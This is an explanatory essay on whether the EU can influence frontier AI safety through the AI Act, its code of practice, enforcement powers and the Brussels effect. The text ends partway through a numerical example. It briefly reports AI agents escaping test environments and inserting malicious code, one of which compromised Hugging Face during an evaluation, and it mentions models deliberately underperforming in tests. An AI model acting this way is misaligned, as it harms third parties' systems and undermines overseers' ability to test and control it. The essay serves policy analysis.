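# Whether Europe can shape global AI safety without leading frontier development

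## Europe's position in frontier AI and the question it raises

On 16 September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed calls from the heads of leading AI companies to slow work on their most advanced systems, or in her words "to pace the frontier". Members of the European Parliament gave her a mixed response. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), the sceptics pointed out that most leading AI developers are outside Europe.

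The European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 states and about 450 million people, has binding safety rules for companies that sell the most capable AI models in its market, but hardly any of those companies are European. Close observers therefore disagree about whether the EU can use rules to shape a technology that others build, mostly outside its jurisdiction.

### What frontier AI is and who builds it

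A large AI model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on thousands of specialised chips, running huge amounts of text, code and images through it and adjusting the parameters until it predicts the material well. They then train it further to follow instructions, use software tools and work through long tasks. The resulting model is called general-purpose because it can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, finding a bug in a program or answering questions about chemistry, and other companies can build it into their own products. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and frontier developers are the companies that build them.

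"Frontier" is a relative term, and AI advances so fast that a developer whose models stop improving soon no longer qualifies. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the success rate of AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks from Stanford University, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years.

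Much of the present worry is also about cybersecurity. Von der Leyen warned the Parliament that models now in development would allow hacking at a level nobody had thought possible, and that Europe's adversaries would soon have them. She also worried about models that help to build more capable versions of themselves. She pointed to cases in which AI agents had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code, and treated them as an early sign of worse to come, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). These dangers grow with the capability of the model, so arguments about frontier safety focus on a handful of companies and mostly leave aside the many thousands that use AI for ordinary work.

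The few companies developing frontier AI are concentrated in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are among the best-known Chinese developers. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. The EU's leading contender is France's Mistral. mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026), an Armenian text of a news report from Brussels, describes a growing recognition that the EU has no model able to rival the leading American or Chinese ones, and mentions doubts about Mistral's performance. OMFIF's *Europe’s AI moment*, an essay from a think tank that works with central banks, is fairly hopeful but acknowledges that Europe has no frontier model to match ChatGPT or Gemini.

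The gap between closed and open-weight AI models gives a rough idea of how far Europe is behind. CEPS cites the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, in which the top closed model (one that users can reach only through its developer) led the top open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) by 3.3% on the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between rival answers. CEPS puts the lag at about six months. The leading open-weight models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, so if the best European models cannot match them, Europe is more than six months behind the best closed models. Nobody has measured Europe's lag, so this is an inference. Votes on everyday answers probably also understate the gap on long, hard tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, where the worrying capabilities show up.

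The OMFIF essay lists the usual reasons for the gap, none of which looks quick to fix. Europe is short of data centres and chip factories, and its energy is expensive by world standards. American firms recruit many of the people European universities train. European capital markets are fragmented and rely on banks, whereas American venture investors can afford to fund ten companies in the hope that one transforms an industry.

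European leaders have not settled how much the gap matters. In the September speech, von der Leyen said "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" and argued that Europe could still draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the message was that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". Von der Leyen sounded more concerned at a Brussels news conference with the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI. She said Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models" and had to speed up, because reliance on foreign AI would leave its progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. The two positions are compatible, but acting on both would draw on the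 same money and attention.

European companies disagree about whether Europe should try to compete at the frontier. Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI tools to law firms, told the reporter of an article on mitk.am that building a competitive frontier laboratory in Europe now looked like wishful thinking. A Mistral representative called retreat from the frontier a strategic mistake, arguing that much of the value stays with whoever creates the technology.

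### Who decides in the EU

The European Commission is the EU's executive, with one member from each of the 27 member states. It alone can propose most EU laws, and it enforces some of them directly, including the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Von der Leyen made her remarks in the State of the Union address, the president's yearly account of what the Commission has done and plans to do. The EU treaties do not require this speech. According to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), it dates from a 2010 agreement between the Commission and the Parliament and helps the Parliament hold the Commission to account. Her call to pace the frontier was therefore a statement of intent that did not bind anyone, including AI laboratories in California.

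The Council of the EU represents the national governments, whose ministers meet there to amend the Commission's proposals and vote on them. Most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, together holding at least 65% of the EU's population. Ministers also consider the interests of their national industries, which for France includes Mistral. The chair passes to a different state every six months, and Ireland holds it in the second half of 2026. mitk.am reports that when Dublin hosted an international AI summit that October, the organisers tried to keep the talks mainly on how businesses use AI. The Council of the EU is distinct from the European Council, where heads of state or government set the EU's general direction but pass no laws, and from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with a wider membership.

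The European Parliament has 720 members, whom voters elect every five years. It amends and votes on most laws jointly with the Council, and neither can pass them without the other. The two settle their differences in negotiations with the Commission called trilogues; those on the AI Act began on 14 June 2023, as Agence Europe reported that summer. The Parliament cannot propose a law itself, so members who wanted to revive the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on compensation for harm from AI that the Commission had withdrawn, had to ask the Commission to do it. In a debate in October 2026, the Commission defended its decision to withdraw the proposal, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

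Working with other powers on AI risk had broad support in that debate, and several members compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons. Michael McNamara, the Irish member who had steered the latest amendments to the AI Act through the Parliament, said the EU had to talk to those it disagrees with, including China. Members split over how far to regulate at home. The leaders of the two largest political groups had already drawn different lessons from von der Leyen's speech in September. Vesti.bg's *Как Европа реагира на речта на Урсула фон дер Лайен* reported that Manfred Weber of the centre-right European People's Party welcomed her attention to AI and asked for more European investment in it, while Iratxe García Pérez of the Socialists and Democrats wanted, among other things, rules on AI in the workplace. Neither measure does much to slow the development of frontier models, though both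 may be worth having.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, including the few so capable that the law treats them as a possible source of large-scale harm. Its staff can ask developers for documents and test their models, and the Commission decides on fines. National authorities handle most other uses of AI. Because the AI Office is not an independent agency, the officials who check frontier developers answer to the same political leadership that negotiates trade with Washington and wants more AI in European factories. CEPS argues that the office needs to be able to run its own tests of models' hacking ability, without relying on developers' own reports.

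The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. The AI Act is not law there, although British companies that sell into the EU have to comply with it, and British ministers have no vote on it. Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. CEPS reports that the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. Von der Leyen named the UK and Canada as partners for joint work on testing. Using "Europe" loosely can hide the difference between the UK and the EU. British success in testing models is evidence that a country without its own frontier developer can build this expertise, but not of what EU law achieves.

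### Four meanings of "shaping AI safety"

Much of the disagreement about European influence comes from people answering different questions. At least four things can count as shaping AI safety, and Europe could succeed at one while making no progress on the others.

Changing how models are built is the most demanding form of influence. A developer in the United States or China would have to train, test or protect a model differently because of something the EU did, for example by running an extra test for knowledge useful in making weapons or by better securing the model's parameters against theft. Companies generally develop one model for the whole world, so such a change would affect users everywhere. It could also reduce dangers that arise before any customer sees the model, such as an agent breaking out of a test. But outsiders can rarely see these changes, and a company that complies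 with EU law may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

Release decisions determine who gets access to a model, when, and with what safeguards. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos from the public and shared it with selected organisations, which limited who could use its hacking skills but did not reduce those skills. The EU could similarly delay or restrict a product in its own market. But if the restriction applies only in the EU, people elsewhere gain nothing from it, and Europeans may just get the product later. For an open-weight model, it is doubtful that the EU could restrict access even within its own market. CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's parameters.

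Influence can also mean changing what other governments require, whether they copy European law, adopt shared testing standards or sign a treaty. The usual precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which OMFIF credits with shaping corporate behaviour well beyond the EU's formal jurisdiction. That claim is about companies, and whether governments followed needs separate evidence. Companies can change their practices worldwide without any new foreign law, and they can also ignore a foreign law copied from Europe's.

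Lastly, Europe can try to protect itself from harm. If power companies and hospitals patch their systems before attackers get hold of a new model, Europeans are safer even if no developer abroad changes anything. How much this helps depends on the danger. Better defences could limit the damage from a wave of criminal hacking, but they would probably do much less against an AI system that its developer can no longer control. Europe would then depend on how people elsewhere had built the system and what their governments had required of them.

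Reactions to the September speech show how easily these meanings get confused. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no clear red lines and no independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also saw no credible plan for a system that nobody can show to be under meaningful human control. He is asking for power over how models are built and whether they are used at all. The questions in OMFIF's essay are much broader: who sets standards, who makes sure the technology serves people, and which industries gain from it. Europe could do well in all those areas without affecting how OpenAI trains its next model.

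Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, took a position between the two. She read the planned invitation to the laboratories as a sign that Europe is positioning itself to govern frontier risks. But she cautioned that the talent and the ability to evaluate systems gained from frontier work compound over time, so Europe needs some technical depth even if it never builds the largest model.

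The main views on European influence differ partly because their supporters do not all mean the same thing by influence. One holds that the EU's market is so valuable that developers will follow its rules rather than lose its customers. Another holds that a rule-maker without frontier developers of its own will lose influence, because it lacks the knowledge and bargaining power to make its rules effective. Some argue that Europe's rules will carry weight only once it has assets that others need, such as computing power or technology they cannot easily get elsewhere. Others think that Europe can have the most influence as a broker, bringing governments and laboratories to agreements that the United States and China would not reach by themselves.

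## What EU law requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act covers products ranging from toys to recruitment software, and only a handful of its articles concern companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the Act, these companies are "providers" of general-purpose AI models, and providers whose models carry "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not the start of enforcement against model providers.

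artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, an annotated copy of part of the law, includes the definition of systemic risk. The risk has to come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It has to affect the EU market significantly, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It also has to be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models. The Commission's list of such harms is more concrete. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, it covers disasters with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI systems that people can no longer control, cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, and dangers to their fundamental rights.

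### How a model comes under the systemic-risk rules

Under Article 51 of the Act (European Commission's consolidated text), a model falls under the stricter rules if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials cannot easily measure that for every model, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

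Take Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Researchers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. In its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

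6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta itself published the same figure. That figure is almost four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that Llama 3.1 405B carries systemic risk. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

Compute is a crude proxy for danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it, so a model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when such progress makes that necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria, set out in the law firm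 Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

The threshold can also cover models that are no longer among the most capable. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest models of its year but is now well behind the frontier. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier Q&A, says that the models in this class may change as the technology advances.

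A provider can contest the presumption that its model presents systemic risks. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can attach arguments that the model is an exception and does not present such risks, but it bears the burden of proof. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. The Commission also has to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

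### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model is dangerous. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU for the authorities to deal with.

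Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer cannot avoid the rules by publishing its model's parameters. Once the parameters are public, however, recalling the model would achieve little.

The Commission's FAQ summarises four duties that Article 55 adds for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical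 infrastructure against theft and misuse.

The Act does not set a pass mark for these tests or a maximum acceptable level of risk. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should evaluate models, particularly before first putting them on the market, using their own staff or outside testers. A company could satisfy that wording with very thorough tests or fairly thin ones. The drafters left the detail to a code of practice.

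### The safety and security chapter of the code, step by step

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025, after independent experts had spent nine months drafting it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter on safety and security, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. That chapter concerns only the few companies under Article 55, while the other two, on transparency and copyright, deal with the Article 53 duties of all providers.

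A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and limit systemic risk across all its models. The law firm Kennedys notes that the framework should cover models in development as well as those on the market or in use. The company describes when during development it will run tests and at what levels of capability it will treat a model as more dangerous. It must also estimate when it will reach the next level. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and must review it at least once a year.

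The company then identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for other risks, such as risks to fundamental rights. It turns each risk into scenarios, such as an untrained person using the model to grow a dangerous virus, so that its testers know what to look for.

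The company next evaluates the risk by gathering what it already knows, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The chapter asks for state-of-the-art testing, with particular attention to elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task when someone simply asks may succeed with better tools, more attempts or extra training, so testers should try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would. They also have to account for the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms during a test.

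Besides running their own tests, signatories must bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators and give them adequate access, time and information. A company can skip this step if its model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and they may not have time for every release.

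The company uses the results to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It compares the model with the risk tiers in its framework, which it must define mainly by measurable capabilities, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not simply continue with development, release or use. It must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again.

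This step is the most demanding in the code and depends the most on the company's judgement, because each signatory sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a limit it considers too high, but two signatories with similar models could still reach opposite decisions while both following the code.

The safeguards come in two kinds. Safety measures change what the model does or who can use it, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or releasing it first to a small group. Security measures protect the model's parameters, because anyone who steals them can remove the other safeguards. A signatory must state which attackers it intends to stop, including at least outsiders without state backing and its own insiders. It does not have to secure a model weaker than one whose parameters anyone can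 already download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

Before it places the model on the EU market, the company writes a model report for the AI Office. The report sets out the test results, the findings of outside evaluators, the safeguards and the reasons the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also has to describe what would make that reasoning fail, such as a new way of getting round the safeguards, and the company updates the report if that happens. The AI Office does not license models, so the company can release the model without waiting for the office to approve the report.

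After release, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. A signatory has two days to file its first report after learning that its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the parameters, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Under the chapter, signatories also commit to making named parts of the organisation responsible for systemic risk, and to not retaliating against staff who take concerns to the authorities.

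### What signing changes in law

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to meet Articles 53 and 55 and find its own way of showing that it does. Article 53 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers that use neither have to present "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether these are adequate. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter described the chapter as one way to comply with the systemic-risk duties.

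The main benefit of signing the code is that a company knows in advance what the AI Office will look for. Signing can also lower a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under a code when it sets the amount. But signing does not give a company immunity, and only a harmonised standard gives a formal presumption that a provider is complying with the law.

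According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code of practice, the AI Office promised to treat early signatories as acting in good faith until August 2026, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That promise has expired. Most of the companies concerned have signed the code, but Meta has not.

### From a request for information to a fine

Providers that bring a general-purpose model to the EU market have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce their duties began a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives providers of models that were already on the market until 2 August 2027, so Meta does not yet have to bring Llama 3.1 405B into compliance. The later deadline matters little for closed models, which developers usually replace within months, but older open-weight models can stay in circulation for years.

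The Commission's powers to investigate and punish took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice" and says they will continue. The AI Office may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

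The mildest of those powers is the request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A legal commentary on Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August 2026. It adds that a company that builds products on another company's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and that the complaint may lead to an inquiry.

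If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, and in that case the article does not require it to exhaust document requests first. The Commission can hire independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

In July 2026, the Commission set out how much access it can demand in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. A provider may have to give access to the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, even beyond what its own employees have. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators are trying. Few outside testers have had access on these terms, which would let an evaluator examine the model without relying on the developer's account of it.

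Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also ask for measures against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. A provider can also offer its own commitments during talks with the AI Office. If the Commission makes these binding, it can close the matter.

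Under the July regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including barring a provider from making a model available. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission also needs at least an initial finding that the provider has broken the law, so it cannot use this power against a dangerous model if the provider appears to have followed the rules.

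Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act, intentionally or through negligence, or for obstructing the earlier stages of enforcement, for example by giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request for measures. It does not have to go through every earlier stage before imposing a fine.

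Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and let it see the evidence against it, with some limits to protect other companies' secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. These procedures suit a dispute over documents better than a model whose dangers become clear within days. The interim measures would be more useful for such a model.

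### Testing and internal deployment

Most of the duties depend on a developer placing a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside a product. The Act resembles the EU's product safety laws in this respect, since they cover goods that companies sell and largely do not regulate work in their laboratories. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites two provisions that exempt work done before release. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 2(8) excludes such activities from the scope of the Act.

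The exemption is narrower in practice for a developer that plans to sell in the EU. The developer must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen long before release. It must also evaluate the model before placing it on the market. Signatories also accept that their safety framework applies to models still in development. A company that never offers a model in the EU has far fewer obligations, however dangerous the model is.

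How EU law applies to internal deployment is less clear. Frontier developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it, to write code, analyse experiments or help build the next model. Under the Commission's FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to help run a chatbot it sells in France would probably be covered.

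It is much less clear whether the duties apply when only the company's own researchers use the model. The preamble to the Act has an exception for purely internal processes, but according to the Commission's 2024 questions and answers, it does not cover models with systemic risk. On that reading, the duties would apply even to a frontier model used only inside the company that built it. But the developer can reasonably argue that using a model to build its successor looks a lot like research and development, which the articles of the Act exempt, and that a preamble cannot override the articles. If the model also runs only in California and no customer in Europe has access to it, the developer's reading is probably the stronger one.

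Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR, an American non-profit that investigated the attack, reported in August that it had happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. If a model in such an attack is already on sale in the EU, its provider has to track and report serious incidents. If the model is unreleased, the provider can argue that the evaluation was exempt testing, even though the attack damaged somebody else's systems. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials and does not obviously fit an agent that gets out of a closed test.

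For now, a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself may have to do little more than notify the AI Office. The Commission can try to close this gap through the guidelines on which it bases its enforcement, but these do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

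## The view that Europe's market lets it set the rules

The AI Act's reliance on sales in the EU leaves a gap for models that never go on sale, but it is also why some people think Europe can influence AI companies based elsewhere. OpenAI and Google want European customers, and once they have changed a product to comply with EU rules, they may find it simpler to sell that version everywhere. If so, Europe can influence AI products without having its own frontier developer, just as it changed how websites handle personal data without having its own Google.

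Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU could spread its rules abroad without international institutions or other states' cooperation. Columbia Law School's account of her article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, contrasts this with treaties, in which political bodies agree on a rule, and with coercion, in which one side threatens sanctions. Under the Brussels effect, companies adopt the rule because it is profitable. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules where no law requires it, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws.

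The idea is popular in Brussels. When the Council of the EU approved the AI Act in 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* traces this claim to Bradford's thinking.

### Bradford's five conditions

In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that an EU law spreads only if five conditions all hold.

The market has to be large and fairly uniform, so that few global companies would give it up. The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write workable rules and punish companies that break them. For frontier AI, that capacity is the AI Office and the Commission's power to fine.

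The EU's rules also have to be the strictest. If another country already demands more, companies that meet its rules can comply with the EU's without changing anything. Bradford points out that the United States has the market and the regulators, but since the early 1990s has mostly lacked the will to adopt the strictest rules.

The targets of the rules must be unable to move away. Capital can leave when a government regulates finance too heavily, but consumers stay where they live, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow the local rules. The AI Act fits this condition well because its main duties apply to models on the EU market wherever the developer trained them, so a developer cannot escape them by moving its laboratory out of the EU. It may even help that most frontier developers are already abroad, since the EU has few laboratories to lose.

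Finally, the product has to be difficult or expensive to split by region. Bradford calls this non-divisibility and says it matters most in the theory because it explains why a company sometimes follows EU rules worldwide and sometimes only in Europe. The obstacle can be legal, since two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It can also be technical, as when engineers build privacy protections into the basic design of a product. Often a company could make two versions but would lose the savings of making one. Bradford adds that some firms could split their products cheaply but choose not to because they do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

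When all these conditions hold, Bradford expects the stricter regulator's rules to prevail even if another great power disagrees. The usual worry about globalisation is the opposite, that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest and governments will relax their rules to keep them.

### Privacy rights spread, but Tesla's restrictions did not

The best-known success is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a 2019 Princeton thesis, which found that 58% of the popular websites it studied gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service. The GDPR guarantees these rights to Europeans. Six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had also adopted similar rules.

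The 58% is decent evidence of a de facto effect, but it does not show how many websites would have offered these rights anyway. California had passed its own privacy law in 2018, and some companies may have been preparing for it. Many websites also did not extend both rights to Americans. Still, a company that has built a system for deleting Europeans' data can let Americans use it at little extra cost. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* similarly explains that multinationals mostly found one GDPR-style standard more efficient than different privacy rules in each country.

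Tesla reacted very differently to revised EU rules on driver assistance in 2018. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the company used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Most of Bradford's conditions seem to have held. Europe is a big car market, the rules were strict enough to force a change, and European drivers would not move abroad to avoid them. But Tesla could offer a different version in Europe at almost no cost, so it had little reason to change its cars elsewhere.

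Frontier AI partly resembles both cases. A large model is expensive to build twice, but its developer can set the software it runs on differently for each country, as Tesla can with its cars.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected for AI

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, analysed the Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act. That draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so their forecast concerns a somewhat different law from the one adopted. In their version of Bradford's theory, a company decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU version of its product elsewhere too.

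Slightly simplified, a company that stays will sell the EU version everywhere if

R₁ − V > R₂ − D

All four terms concern business outside the EU. R₁ is the revenue from the EU version, and V is the extra cost of keeping that version compliant for customers outside the EU. R₂ is the revenue from a version that ignores EU rules, and D is the cost of making and running it. The one-off cost of complying with EU law is left out because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe. Rules whose costs are mostly one-off are therefore the most likely to spread.

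Whether a company applies a European rule worldwide depends heavily on how early in development it would have to split its product into two versions, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. If a rule requires a change near the start of a model's development, such as different training data, a company that limits the change to Europe has to maintain two separate products from that point on. But a company can easily show a required on-screen notice only to users in Europe.

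They expected several of the draft's requirements for high-risk systems to spread:

- **Risk management.** Companies often have one risk department for the whole business, and setting up a new process is mostly a one-off cost.
- **Documentation.** Once a company has described a system's purpose, accuracy and likely failures for EU regulators, it can give the same documents to other customers, and few of them will object.
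- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** These may require changes to the underlying model, which the company would then use everywhere, as long as the changes do not make the product much worse.
- **Training data.** Better data means an early fork. But if the EU insisted on European data, companies would have to build separate systems, and the effect would disappear.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the bans were unlikely to spread beyond the EU, because a company can withhold a banned product from the EU alone. Labels telling people that they are talking to a chatbot are easy to add and just as easy to leave out elsewhere, so they would spread only if customers came to see them as a sign of honesty. AI for border control or credit scoring would mostly stay regional, because governments and lenders tend to buy from local suppliers. They therefore thought the draft Act was less likely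 to spread than one would expect from the AI industry's general features.

By one estimate, the EU accounts for at least 15% of the global AI market. Spending data for Europe suggested about 20%, and the Commission had assumed 22%, the EU's share of the software market. The estimates are rough and four years old, but they give an idea of how much a developer would lose by leaving the EU market.

The market also has to consist largely of companies that operate across borders. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which spread through a global industry, with its rules on metals, which did not spread because metal companies sold mostly in their own region. American frontier developers look much more like the chemical companies. The case was harder to make for Chinese developers in 2022, because the country's big technology firms mostly operated only in China or already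 sold separate products abroad.

### One training run for every market

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. They said this depended partly on whether the final Act would cover such models and whether compliance would require changes as early as the first stage of training. The final Act does cover them, but only some of its duties require changes that early.

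A frontier developer normally trains one large model and serves it to every market. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and frontier training runs now cost many times as much. A second run for Europe would also take up chips and researchers that the company needs for its next model. If EU law leads a developer to filter material on dangerous viruses out of its training data, customers in Texas will probably get the filtered model too.

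Security is even harder to split between markets. Users in Berlin and Chicago rely on copies of the same model parameters, so guarding the European copy would be pointless if thieves could take the American one. A developer that meets the Act's security duty therefore has to protect the model everywhere.

Test results are also hard to confine to Europe. If evaluators working on an EU report discover that a model gives real help with a nerve agent, the developer then knows this about the model it sells in America. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that American courts might conclude that the company had good reason to know of the danger there. A drawback they mention is that some companies might separate their products and risk teams to avoid this. That separation would be hard to make convincing if the company sells a single frontier model in both markets.

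Most of the duties in Article 55 of the Act are of this kind, and none requires a developer to wait for approval. It would be hard to design duties much better suited to the Brussels effect, which is the best reason to think a law with modest fines could still matter in California.

The safeguards around the finished model are much easier to vary by region. A developer can filter requests from Europe more strictly, give only some countries access to a hacking tool, or pick a different release date for each market.

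### A developer's four options in numbers

A hypothetical developer earns €50 billion a year, €10 billion of it in the EU. After paying for the computing that serves its customers, it keeps half of its revenue, or €5 billion from the EU and €20 billion from elsewhere. It releases one major model a year.

The developer faces one of two rules. The lighter rule requires it to test and document its models, which costs €100 million a year and makes no noticeable difference to customers. The heavier rule also requires a three-month wait before each release, a wait the real AI Act does not impose.

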